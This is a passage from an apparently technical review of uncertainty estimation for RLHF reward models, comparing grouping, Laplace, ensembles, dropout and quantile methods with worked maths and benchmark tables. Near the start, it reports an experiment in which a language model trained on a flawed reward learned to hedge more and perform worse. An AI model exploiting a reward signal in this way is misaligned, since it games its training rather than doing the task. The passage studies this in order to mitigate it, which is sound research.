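Grouping raised the average of the two measures for all four models, by between 1.5 and 11.4 percentage points, while averaging four dropout passes did not help. But grouping also sharply lowered the benchmark's own accuracy measure, which requires every correct answer to score above every wrong one. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork V1 and from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM. Whether grouping is worthwhile depends on how much harm comes from merging a right answer with a wrong one.

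Viswanathan and colleagues therefore also trained language models on the grouped rewards. In a controlled experiment, they built reward models from two mixtures of preference pairs. Either 80% or 90% of the pairs rewarded following instructions, and the rest rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". With the 80% mixture, a language model trained on the raw reward hedged more and more and got worse at the task, while grouping limited the hedging and preserved task performance. Clipping extreme rewards worked well with the 90% mixture but failed badly with the 80% one.

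They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, with each of the four reward models, using two strengths of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Across three benchmarks, grouping improved results by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and made no clear difference in the other 14. The table shows accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, averaged over three runs. Before this training, the model scored 47.2%.

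| Reward model | Weak penalty, raw | Grouped | Strong penalty, raw | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0% | 49.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1% | 47.8% | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | 39.5% | 45.9% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| ArmoRM | 19.1% | 38.0% | 20.8% | 45.1% |

The largest gains came where training on the raw reward had made the model much worse, so they were mostly recovered losses. Both of ArmoRM's grouped scores are still below the untrained model's. The drop for Skywork V2 came from one failed run, in which the model answered the examples in its prompt instead of the question. Grouping added about 15% to training time. These results support treating near-equal rewards as ties, but they don't show whether dropout spread is higher on wrong verdicts.

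### The Laplace approximation for a linear head

The Laplace approximation derives its spread from the training data, so the size of the spread is not arbitrary as it is with dropout. The simplest case is a reward model with a linear final layer and all other layers fixed. Let z be the difference between the two responses' features and w the final layer's weights, so that the margin is wᵀz.

Before training, assume that each weight comes from a Gaussian centred on zero with variance 1/λ. Under Bradley–Terry, after training pairs with feature differences zᵢ (preferred minus rejected), the log-probability of a set of weights is

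log P(w | data) = sum of log σ(wᵀzᵢ) − (λ/2)‖w‖² + constant.

The first term is the usual training loss with its sign reversed, and the second is an ordinary penalty on large weights. Training therefore finds the most probable weights, ŵ. At this peak the slope is zero, so close to it the curve depends mainly on the curvature:

log P(w | data) ≈ constant − ½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ), with H = λI + sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ,

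where pᵢ is the predicted probability for pair i and I is the identity matrix. This is the logarithm of a Gaussian with centre ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. The margin of a new pair then has mean ŵᵀz and standard deviation

√(zᵀH⁻¹z).

Suppose there are two features and λ is 1. In 400 training pairs, the responses differ by one unit in the first feature, and the model gives each verdict a probability of 0.8. Each pair adds 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to the curvature, for a total of 65 including λ. Only four pairs differ in the second feature, all predicted at 0.5, so its curvature is 2. A new pair that differs by one unit in the first feature has a standard deviation of 1/√65 = 0.12, while one that differs by one unit in the second has 1/√2 = 0.71. Ten times as many pairs of both kinds would reduce these to 0.04 and 0.30. Adding only pairs of the first kind would leave the 0.71 unchanged. Similarly, more English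 comparisons may not reduce uncertainty about Swahili ones.

The method therefore detects differences that rarely varied in training. Averaging over the Gaussian moves the preference probability towards 0.5, and moves it further for pairs with more uncertainty. This averaging never changes the verdict, but unlike a single temperature, it can change which verdicts look least certain.

The method can't detect errors in the fixed features. If the network represents a right and a wrong Swahili answer almost identically, z is close to zero. The margin and its standard deviation are then also close to zero, so the method predicts a near-even preference with little uncertainty. H contains the features and predicted probabilities but not the training labels, so if people often contradicted the model on one kind of pair, this would affect the uncertainty only indirectly, through the fitted weights.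 The method can also miss a bias towards length, because response length varies widely in most training data and the method treats its weight as well determined.

### Extending Laplace to adapter weights

Applying the same method to every weight is impractical, because H for a model with 7 billion parameters would have 7 billion rows and columns. *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) applies it to the LoRA adapter weights instead, an approach called Laplace-LoRA. Llama2-7B has about 6 million of these weights in the paper's setup, which is still too many for a full matrix, so Laplace-LoRA ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's part of H with two smaller matrices. One is built from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients with respect to its outputs.

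The adapters affect the output non-linearly, so the method treats the model as linear for small changes in their weights. For a preference classifier, the gradient g of the margin with respect to those weights replaces z, and the standard deviation becomes √(gᵀH⁻¹g). Two responses with the same final features can still have different gradients in earlier layers, so this standard deviation can include some uncertainty that an approximation over the linear head alone leaves out. It still covers only small changes to one model and omits uncertainty about what a model with different pretraining might have learned.

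Yang and colleagues tested calibration on six sets of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, not on preferences. The averages over the six are:

| Method | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.0% |
| Dropout, 10 passes | 17.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 6.4% |
| Laplace, output layer only | 5.4% |
| Laplace, all adapter weights | 4.8% |

Dropout hardly helped, while Laplace on all the adapter weights gave the lowest average. But temperature scaling achieved most of that improvement with one fitted number. The Laplace versions in this comparison also used held-out labels to choose λ. When no held-out labels are available, Laplace can choose λ from the training data alone, which is an advantage on small datasets. Laplace added 1–5% to memory use. The experiment measured accuracy, ECE and log loss, so it doesn't show whether Laplace ranks errors better than entropy does.

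*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, applied Laplace-LoRA to a Bradley–Terry reward model. This gives each response's reward a mean and a variance, and the variance was used to penalise uncertain rewards in best-of-N sampling. The evaluation measured the quality of the selected responses, not whether the model was wrong more often on uncertain pairs.

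The variance of a single reward can include uncertainty about an arbitrary offset that cancels when two responses are compared. Suppose a feature of the linear head depends only on the prompt and has a value of 3. Because it is the same for both responses, training adds no curvature and its weight keeps the prior variance of 1. This adds 9 to the variance of each reward but nothing to the variance of the margin. *RewardUQ* builds its bounds on a preference from separate bounds on the two rewards, taking the highest plausible reward for one response and the lowest for the other. These bounds can be much wider than the actual uncertainty about the preference, so it is better to calculate the spread of the margin directly where possible.

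### Models that output a variance

Other reward models learn to predict their own variance. The Uncertainty-aware Reward Model, which Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of the same name, has 8 billion parameters and learns from ratings of attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. For each attribute it outputs a mean μ and the logarithm of a standard deviation s. Apart from a constant, the loss for a rating R is

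log s + (R − μ)² / (2s²).

Increasing s reduces the penalty for a rating far from the mean μ but increases the log s term in the loss. The loss is lowest when s² equals the average squared distance between the ratings and μ. Unlike pairwise labels, ratings give the variance s² a definite scale.

Lou and colleagues call the variance aleatoric, but it can also include the model's own errors. If two raters give a response 2 and 4 and the model predicts 3, the best-fitting variance is 1. If both raters give 4 and the model predicts 3, the best-fitting variance is still 1, even though the raters agree. Consistent with this, they found much larger variances on arithmetic prompts, which they used as unfamiliar data, and they attribute the increase to the model's lack of knowledge. To measure epistemic uncertainty separately, they train three such models and take the largest gap between their rewards.

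Whether the predicted variance is meaningful depends on the training loss. Lou and colleagues also tried drawing a random score from the predicted distribution and penalising its squared distance from the rating. The average penalty is (μ − R)² + s², where μ and s are the distribution's mean and standard deviation and R is the rating, so this loss pushes the variance towards zero however much people disagree. The version trained this way scored higher on RewardBench (92.9 against 91.7), but they used the likelihood version for their work on uncertainty.

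On 2,000 held-out prompts, discarding responses with high variance raised accuracy. This suggests that the variance carries some information about errors, though the test did not compare it with discarding narrow margins. The measure also adds up the attributes' variances without the weights that combine the attributes into a reward, so disagreement about verbosity can make a response look uncertain even if verbosity hardly affects its reward.

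*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) drops the Gaussian assumption and predicts several quantiles of the reward. It uses the median as the reward and the width of an interval between quantiles as the uncertainty. It uses held-out data to choose an interval that contains the observed reward at least a set share of the time, such as 90%. This guarantee holds on average for new responses that resemble the held-out ones, but RLHF keeps changing the responses a reward model has to score.

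A model can also estimate a variance for the preference probability. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, train a model that takes example preferences and a pair of responses as input and outputs a Beta distribution over the probability that one response is better. The mean is the usual Bradley–Terry probability, and a separate parameter, the concentration τ, sets how narrow the distribution is. With a mean of 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.18 when τ is 4 and 0.04 when τ is 99.

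They prove that, with N training examples and a uniform prior, the loss for any pair is lowest when the concentration τ equals 2 + N/λ, where λ is the strength of a penalty that developers choose. The ideal concentration is therefore the same for easy and hard pairs. It reflects the number of training examples, and the loss doesn't reward higher uncertainty on pairs the model hasn't learned to judge.

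## Which method wins on the same data?

Results for ensembles, dropout and the Laplace approximation are hard to compare when they come from different models and datasets. Three studies from 2026 compared several methods directly. *RewardUQ*, the only one that used pairs of language model responses, found no overall winner and found that the starting model mattered more than the method. The other two used simulated robots and ratings of single responses. Each introduced a new method and found that it did better than most or all of the alternatives.

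### What RewardUQ compared

| Method | Source of the spread | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model | 32 billion parameters |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 adapters, each with its own final layer | 4 billion |
| Dropout on an implicit reward | 20 dropout passes | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace approximation for one linear layer on a frozen model | 32 billion |

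The dropout method has no separate reward model. It uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs directly. The trained model still implies a reward for each response:

r(x, y) = λ log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt,

where π is the probability the trained model gives the response, π₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and λ is a constant. If training made a response more likely, its reward is higher. Dropout acts just before the model's output layer, so each pass gives slightly different probabilities and therefore a different reward.

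The Bayesian linear head is a simplified version of the Laplace approximation described earlier. It leaves the factor p(1 − p) out of the curvature H, because the factor changes whenever the model learns from new labels, which would mean recomputing the whole sum. Omitting it makes the model look more certain, by a different amount for each feature. In the earlier example with 400 pairs at a predicted probability of 0.8, the standard deviation falls from 0.12 to 0.05. For the feature that varied in only four pairs, it falls from 0.71 to 0.45.

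Every method gives each response a reward r and an uncertainty u, which define an interval from r − βu to r + βu. The multiplier β is 2 for the head ensemble and dropout, but 0.5 for the Bayesian head.

The study trained these models on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000). The starting point was either Qwen3, a family of general-purpose language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, or Skywork-Reward-V2, a set of Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. All results are averages over RewardBench's chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning categories.

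### Scoring confident mistakes

*RewardUQ* counts a verdict as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap. With rewards of 2 and 1, intervals of ±0.4 make the verdict confident and intervals of ±0.6 don't. Each verdict is also right or wrong, which gives four categories. Suppose a model judges 100 pairs:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 50 | 5 |
| Unconfident | 30 | 15 |

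The ranking score rewards confident right verdicts and penalises confident wrong ones:

score = CT / (w + α(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + αw),

where CT and CF are the shares of all pairs that are confident and right or confident and wrong, and w is the share of verdicts that are right. With α = 0, the score is the share of right verdicts that are confident minus the share of wrong verdicts that are confident, so overall accuracy doesn't count. With α = 1, it is simply CT − CF. *RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2. In the example, w is 0.80 and the score is

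0.50 / 0.84 − 0.05 / 0.36 = 0.46.

Two other hypothetical models with the same accuracy show what the score favours.

| Model | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Error rate when confident | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 50 | 5 | 9% | 0.46 |
| Always confident | 80 | 20 | 20% | 0.40 |
| Cautious | 30 | 1 | 3% | 0.33 |

The always-confident model scores higher than the cautious one, even though it has no useful uncertainty estimate. For a model with 80% accuracy, treating more verdicts as confident raises the score whenever over 70% of the added verdicts are right. By Chow's rule, this 70% break-even point is the right threshold for a user who considers an error about 3.3 times as bad as a referral. If an error is ten times as bad, the cautious model is the best of the three. The break-even point also depends on the model's accuracy, rising to 77% for a model that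 is right 90% of the time. A model can therefore rank first here and still be a poor choice for a particular decision.

### An error measure that forgives wide intervals

*RewardUQ* also combines the two reward intervals into bounds on the preference probability, as described earlier:

upper bound = σ( (r + βu) − (r′ − βu′) ).

The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) measures how far the observed frequency exceeds the upper bound. Suppose responses in a bin win 80% of the time. An average upper bound of 0.75 adds an error of 0.05, weighted by the bin's share of pairs, while an upper bound of 0.85 or 1.00 adds none. Because the study counts every pair in both orders, the lower bounds have the same error.

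A model whose intervals always run from 0 to 1 would therefore have a perfect EBCE. The ranking score penalizes this extreme case by giving zero to a model that is never confident, but the EBCE does not penalize intervals for being wider than necessary.

Intervals that are far too narrow can also get a low EBCE. If they have zero width, the upper bound is the predicted probability, and the EBCE counts only the bins where that prediction is too low. The swapped pairs give each of these bins a mirror image where the prediction is too high by the same amount, so the EBCE is half the ECE. A model with an ECE of 0.08 would have an EBCE of 0.04 without any uncertainty estimate. When the ECE is also low, a low EBCE is therefore weak evidence that the intervals are good.

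### What RewardUQ found

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the head ensemble beat it on UltraFeedback. Both methods keep the language model frozen, so they depend heavily on what it already represents. They gained the most from starting with Skywork-Reward-V2. When they started from the general-purpose Qwen3 models, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, both of which adapt the language model.

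Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to their overconfidence. Accuracy generally rose or levelled off with size, but confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct predictions rose. In the calibration charts for the 0.6-billion and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, the smaller model more often predicted probabilities near 0.5, and was slightly overconfident when its predictions were further from 0.5.

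Calibration differed little between methods. The study reports an ECE below 0.10 and an EBCE below 0.04 across its configurations. The only visible instability was in the head ensemble, whose EBCE rose sharply on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, possibly because of overfitting.

### How far the findings hold

The methods are similarly calibrated partly because of how the study chose its models. For each method, it tried a grid of training settings and discarded those with an ECE above 0.05 or an EBCE above 0.01 on UltraFeedback's 1,000 validation pairs. It then picked the remaining setting with the highest ranking score. This is a sensible way to build a good model, but it doesn't show how hard each method is to calibrate, because a method that passes with one setting in 27 looks the same as one that passes with all of them. The reported ECEs show that each method can be reasonably calibrated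 after tuning, not that it usually is.

The tuning grids were also unequal, with 27 combinations for the head ensemble and dropout and nine for the other two methods. So the Bayesian head did well despite a smaller search. But the tuning used UltraFeedback, the dataset where the head ensemble beat the Bayesian head, so some of the change in ranking may reflect how well the chosen settings carried over to other data.

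Starting from a reward-tuned model plausibly helps, but the evidence is mostly about accuracy. Skywork-Reward-V2 had already learned from about 400 times as many pairs as UltraFeedback contains. Better accuracy raises the ranking score even when the uncertainty estimate is useless. For example, a model that is always confident scores 0.40 at 80% accuracy and 0.62 at 90%. In the supplementary results, the tuned models had higher accuracy and more confident right verdicts, but the results don't show how much better the models separated right from wrong verdicts at a given accuracy.

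Model size also makes the methods harder to rank. Only the two frozen-model methods, the Bayesian head and the head ensemble, were tested on models with more than 4 billion parameters, so the Bayesian head's lead at that size is only over the head ensemble.

A more basic problem is the overlap rule, which treats the two rewards' uncertainties as if they always added up, although any uncertainty they share cancels in the margin. The variance of the margin is

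variance of (r − r′) = u² + u′² − 2 × covariance.

Suppose both rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The margin's standard deviation is then 0.63, but the overlap rule effectively uses 2. If the errors were independent, it would be 1.41, still less than 2. The rule is exact only if the errors have a correlation of −1.

The earlier ensemble, whose three members gave very different rewards but the same preference, is an extreme case. Its intervals overlap almost completely, so *RewardUQ* would class the verdict as unconfident. The penalty that pulls the rewards of *RewardUQ*'s ensembles towards zero reduces this problem. Changing β can correct intervals that are too wide on average, but not covariance that varies between pairs. Methods whose errors on the two responses in a pair are more strongly correlated will look less confident than they should,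 which may change their ranking.

*RewardUQ* left out reinforcement learning to test the uncertainty estimates without the complications of training a language model, so its ranking of methods is untested on any of the four decisions. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used a head ensemble with the same kind of bounds to select pairs for labelling, but it compared selection rules, not uncertainty methods.

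### Five methods on simulated robots

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared five methods on twelve control tasks, including walking, steering through a maze and twirling a pen with a robot hand. Each pair consisted of two 50-step recordings. The reward model summed its scores for every step in a recording, and the Bradley–Terry formula turned the difference between the two totals into a preference. The models had two hidden layers of 64 units and learned from 68 labels. A program generated the labels from each task's true reward, and roughly 5–15% of them were wrong.

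Their own method, PreferenceEKF, first trains a network on eight of the labelled pairs and saves 200 snapshots of its weights. It finds the main directions in which the snapshots differ and puts a Gaussian over positions along those directions, which is much cheaper than a Gaussian over all the weights. After each new label, it updates the Gaussian with an extended Kalman filter, a method widely used in robotics to track a hidden state from noisy measurements. For a single direction with mean m and variance s, the update is

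gain = s × h / (h² × s + v)

new mean = m + gain × (label − predicted probability)

new variance = s − gain × h × s,

where h is how fast the predicted probability changes along that direction, and v is the assumed noise in the label. In the study s starts at 0.07 and v is fixed at 0.07. Suppose moving one unit along the direction changes the margin by 2. At a predicted probability of 0.5, h is 0.5 and the gain is 0.4, so a label of 1 moves the mean by 0.2 and cuts the variance to 0.056. If the model already predicted 0.95, the same label would move the mean by only 0.005 and barely change the variance.

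The filter assumes a fixed noise variance of 0.07, which is a rough approximation. The variance of a 50:50 label is 0.25, more than three times as high, so the filter gives too much weight to labels on evenly matched pairs and its uncertainty shrinks too quickly. Zhou and Biyik found that performance was sensitive to all the noise settings.

The comparison covers PreferenceEKF, an ensemble of five networks, dropout, a Laplace approximation over all the weights, and a method that samples many plausible versions of the last layer. Each method ran twice, once choosing its own queries by mutual information and once receiving random ones. The table shows the average log-likelihood on test pairs over the course of learning, where higher is better.

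| Method | Gain from choosing queries | p-value of the gain | PreferenceEKF's lead when both choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 | – |
| Ensemble | 0.12 | below 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 | 0.25 |
| Laplace | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.21 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | below 0.001 | 0.01 |

PreferenceEKF made the best predictions or tied for best, but using its uncertainty to choose queries gave no clear benefit. This helped the ensemble most, although the ensemble also had more room to improve. A method can therefore predict better without its uncertainty estimate being more useful for choosing queries. When Zhou and Biyik switched to labels from crowdworkers, choosing queries by uncertainty helped none of the methods. They suggest that the workers' differing preferences were hard for these models to represent.

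The ensemble did worse partly because it had too few members. In a separate test with three seeds, its final log-likelihood improved from −0.52 with five members to −0.31 with 100, while PreferenceEKF scored −0.22 and −0.26 with the same numbers of samples. Dropout scored −0.77 and −0.72, both worse than the −0.69 from always answering 50:50. PreferenceEKF was also much faster, taking about 12 minutes for an active run, compared with 355 for Laplace and 780 for last-layer sampling. The other methods were slower mainly because they reprocess all the earlier labels after each new one.

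The calibration results are less certain. PreferenceEKF had the lowest ECE, and the ensemble that chose its own queries had the lowest Brier score, with PreferenceEKF second. The chart's caption describes one walking task with three seeds, but the appendix describes results pooled over all the tasks.

It is also unclear how Zhou and Biyik calculated ECE, which matters because their code always places the preferred recording second. If they binned the probability that the second recording wins, rather than the confidence in the predicted winner, their ECE has the flaw described earlier for datasets that always list the preferred response first. The Brier score is the same either way, so it is the more reliable of the two results, and the ensemble has the better Brier score.

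### Twelve baselines on ratings

Pan and colleagues tested the quantile-based reward model described earlier against twelve other methods. All of them used the same Llama 3 reward model with a small network on top, and predicted ratings for single responses. The ratings were for helpfulness in HelpSteer, overall quality in UltraFeedback and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF.

For each method, Pan and colleagues ranked the test responses by uncertainty, kept the less uncertain half, and measured how well the method's own predictions matched the ratings in that half. The table gives mean squared error and R², the share of variation in the ratings that the predictions explain. Clear, one of the strongest baselines, builds intervals that combine epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

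| Method | HelpSteer R² | HelpSteer error | UltraFeedback R² | UltraFeedback error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.611 | 0.563 | 1.481 |
| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.437 | 0.607 | 0.949 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.433 | 0.632 | 0.473 |
| Clear | 0.521 | 0.396 | 0.770 | 0.432 |
| Quantile model | 0.543 | 0.387 | 0.794 | 0.383 |

The quantile model also led on PKU-SafeRLHF, with an R² of 0.985 against 0.955 for the best baseline. It came first on every measure and dataset.

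The size of the advantage is harder to interpret because each method chose its own half of the responses. R² equals 1 minus the error divided by the variance of the ratings, so the variance in each half can be calculated from the table. On UltraFeedback, the error in the ensemble's half was 68% lower than in the random half, but the variance was also 62% lower (about 1.3 versus 3.4). The ensemble had mostly picked responses with similar ratings, which are easier to predict. For the quantile model, the error was 74% lower and the variance 45% lower, so more of its improvement reflects better predictions.

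Even this doesn't isolate the uncertainty estimate, because the methods make different predictions and a more accurate one will have lower error on almost any half of the responses. Reporting each method's error on all the responses would have helped separate prediction accuracy from the quality of the uncertainty estimates. Pan and colleagues describe their intervals as calibrated, but none of their three measures shows how often the intervals contain the true rating.

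### Why the scores don't combine

The most consistent finding across studies is that the ranking of existing methods depends on the data and the measure. In *RewardUQ*, whether the Bayesian head or the head ensemble ranks higher depends on the dataset. In Zhou and Biyik's study, one method has the best ECE and another has the best Brier score. Among Pan and colleagues' baselines, Clear has the highest R² on UltraFeedback, but another method has a lower squared error.

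Dropout was the weakest method in Zhou and Biyik's study and had the lowest R² of the twelve baselines on all three of Pan and colleagues' datasets. It beat two methods in *RewardUQ* when the starting model was general-purpose, but it also retrained the language model, which the other two kept frozen. Results for the Laplace approximation conflict. A simplified version for a linear head, trained on tens of thousands of pairs, led most of *RewardUQ*'s comparisons, whereas a version for the whole network, trained on 68 pairs, did poorly on the control tasks. With such different amounts of data, the results are weak evidence about the Laplace approximation in general.

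Averaging the studies' scores would not resolve this because the scores measure different things. *RewardUQ* counts non-overlapping intervals, Zhou and Biyik score probabilities for pairs of recordings, and Pan and colleagues measure errors in ratings. A ranking score of 0.5, for example, is not comparable to an R² of 0.5.

None of the three studies tests whether these methods find wrong verdicts better than a single reward model's ordinary probability, which takes almost no extra compute. A direct test would give every method the same starting model and the same pairs, measure the spread of the margin, and compare each method's error rate with that of the single-model probability at equal coverage.

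## Does uncertainty still track error on pairs unlike the training data?

In most tests, uncertainty still tracks errors on unfamiliar pairs, but less closely than on familiar ones. It tracks them least well when the wrong answer has features the classifier has learned to associate with good answers, such as an elaborate style. Some estimates identify unfamiliar pairs but don't help much to predict which ones the classifier will get wrong.

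### Three kinds of shift

A pair can differ from the training data in its prompt, as when a classifier trained on cooking questions has to compare answers to a legal question. The responses can also differ while the prompts stay the same, perhaps because a newer language model wrote them. When developers optimise a language model against the classifier, the model's responses drift towards whatever the classifier overrates.

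Shifts in the responses should weaken the link between uncertainty and error more than shifts in the prompt. Both responses answer the same prompt, so if an unusual prompt distorts both of a reward model's scores by the same amount, the margin between them stays the same, whereas an error in only one score changes it. Optimised responses are the hardest case because optimisation selects for responses the classifier misjudges, while a change of topic produces such mistakes only incidentally.

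### Unusual pairs and wrong verdicts

Detecting that a pair is unusual is a different task from predicting that the verdict on it is wrong. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 familiar pairs and 60 of 100 unfamiliar ones. Suppose also that its uncertainty estimate has the same low value for every familiar pair and the same high value for every unfamiliar pair. The estimate's AUROC for detecting unfamiliar pairs is 1. Its AUROC for detecting errors among all 200 pairs is 0.70, which looks respectable, but among the unfamiliar pairs alone it is 0.5, so it doesn't help identify which of those verdicts are wrong. If the classifier were also right on 90 of the unfamiliar pairs, the overall AUROC for errors would fall to 0.5, while detection of unfamiliar pairs would still be perfect.

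In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found that distance from familiar data did not reliably predict errors in language models that choose from a fixed list of options. They included distance in a risk score fitted on two example shifts, and the score treated distant inputs as likely errors. That held for some tasks, such as choosing among many user intents. It failed on an easy task with new categories, and on knowledge questions that resembled the familiar data but that the models answered confidently and wrongly. They therefore removed distance from the score and used it only to choose which acceptance threshold to apply, which changed the results little.

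### Translated and scrambled summaries

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on preference data in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. They used a reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, and trained on human comparisons of English summaries. They translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish. The table averages results across the three languages.

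| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | 87% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 81% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 86% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 84% |

The last column adds the ECE to the accuracy, which gives the average confidence if the model was overconfident at every confidence level. On that assumption, translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points but confidence by only about one point. Translating the prompts lowered confidence by about six points and accuracy by two, so calibration improved. Machine translation may also have blurred the differences that made people prefer one summary over the other, which would explain some of the lost accuracy.

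LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random to vary the size of the shift. When they changed the responses slightly, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became more overconfident. Under heavy changes, confidence fell far enough that calibration was better than on the original text.

Good calibration under heavy scrambling is not very reassuring. LeVine and colleagues acknowledge that the original preference may no longer hold once the summaries are close to gibberish. If the labels are effectively random, a model can get a low ECE by outputting about 0.5 for every pair. The translated summaries gave results similar to those at a scrambling rate of about 15%, so the overconfidence under light scrambling is probably the better guide to realistic shifts.

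Scrambling only the prompts had surprisingly little effect, even when every word was random. This suggests that the reward model scored the summaries partly without using the post. A model that makes little use of the prompt will show little extra uncertainty when the prompt is strange.

They also tested a way to detect shifted pairs, the energy score:

energy = −log( exp(r) + exp(r′) ),

where r and r′ are the two rewards. Low rewards give a high energy, which counts as a sign that the pair is unusual. The AUROC for telling translated pairs from English ones was 0.63 when only the prompt changed, 0.73 when only the responses changed and 0.77 when both did. Even in the last case, a threshold that put 95% of one group on the right side put 60% of the other on the wrong side.

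A more basic weakness of the energy score is that it depends on the raw rewards, which have an arbitrary offset. Two bad answers to an ordinary question can look unusual because both get low rewards. Optimised responses would look more familiar than the training data because their rewards are inflated. LeVine and colleagues measured only how well the score detects unusual inputs, so their results don't show whether verdicts with high energy were wrong more often.

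### Measuring distance from the training data

Xu and colleagues measure distance from the training data with a spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP). They added it to a pairwise preference model built on the 2024 model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and trained the preference model on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference, a set of human comparisons.

The network first turns the prompt and both responses into a list of 4,096 numbers, h. Distances between these lists are informative only if unlike pairs get unlike lists, and ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Spectral normalisation limits how far a layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If a block of the network adds its output f(h) to its input h, and f stretches distances by a factor of at most c, then

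‖(h + f(h)) − (h′ + f(h′))‖ ≥ (1 − c) ‖h − h′‖.

If c is below 1, two different inputs can't map to the same point. But Xu and colleagues apply the normalisation to only one linear layer, in the last block, with a limit of c = 1. The right-hand side is then zero, so the inequality guarantees nothing. How well h preserves distances therefore depends mainly on the fine-tuned network's weights.

The next layer converts h into D = 4,096 random features,

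φ(h) = √(2/D) cos(Wh + b),

where W and b contain random numbers that training never changes. The useful property of these features is that the product φ(h)ᵀφ(h′) is approximately exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2). It is close to 1 for two nearly identical pairs and close to 0 for two distant ones. Trained weights β then give the margin, g = φ(h)ᵀβ.

After training, one more pass through the data builds the matrix

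H = τI + sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)φᵢφᵢᵀ,

which is the same matrix as in the Laplace approximation for a linear head, with random features in place of feature differences. The uncertainty score and the final margin are

u = √(1 + λ φᵀH⁻¹φ) and margin = g / u.

Xu and colleagues set τ to 0.001 and λ to 10. Suppose a new pair is nearly identical to n training pairs, each with a predicted probability of 0.8, and has nothing in common with the rest. The variance φᵀH⁻¹φ is then 1/(0.001 + 0.16n). The last column of the table applies the correction to a margin of 1.4, which would otherwise give an 80% preference.

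| Similar training pairs | Variance | u | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 6.2 | 7.9 | 54% |
| 60 | 0.10 | 1.43 | 73% |
| 100 | 0.06 | 1.27 | 75% |

A pair unlike anything in training would score about 100 and get a prediction near 50:50. In the experiments, no benchmark pair scored above 10, and only about 2% scored above 1.45. By this measure, nearly every benchmark pair was as familiar as one with dozens of similar pairs in the training data. Either the benchmarks are that similar to HelpSteer2, or the network gives similar features to pairs that differ in important ways. In the range of scores that occurred, dividing by u changes the probabilities only slightly more for some pairs than for others, so u is mainly useful for ranking pairs.

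### How closely distance tracked errors

The SNGP needs only one model and one run per ordering of a pair, and it was almost as accurate as the same model with an ordinary final layer. It scored 87.3% on RewardBench, compared with 87.7% for the ordinary version, and 68.0% on RM-Bench, compared with 68.7%.

Average uncertainty was higher on both benchmarks than on HelpSteer2's training and validation pairs. The difference remained when Xu and colleagues compared pairs with similar margins, so u measures more than how close a verdict was. It therefore detects unfamiliar data, at least on average.

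They also sorted the pairs into tenths by uncertainty and found that accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. They report p-values below 10⁻²⁹ on RewardBench and 10⁻¹³⁶ on RM-Bench. A p-value is the chance of seeing a correlation at least this strong if none existed, and for a given correlation it shrinks as the sample grows. With RM-Bench's 11,943 pairs, a correlation of only 0.03 would already have a p-value of about 0.001. Those pairs come from just 1,327 prompts, so they are not independent, and the true p-value is larger than the reported one.

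The correlations themselves, which Xu and colleagues give on their conference poster, are −0.21 for RewardBench and −0.23 for RM-Bench. Since each verdict is either right or wrong, a rank correlation ρ can be converted to an AUROC:

AUROC = 0.5 + |ρ| / √(12a(1 − a)),

where a is the accuracy. This gives about 0.68 on RewardBench and 0.64 on RM-Bench. Distance from the training data therefore does carry information about errors, but only a moderate amount. The correlation of 0.36 that Gleave and Irving found for ensembles is not comparable, because they measured error against known probabilities instead of single labels.

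### Referring distant pairs to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues then sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, and compared the results with those from sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

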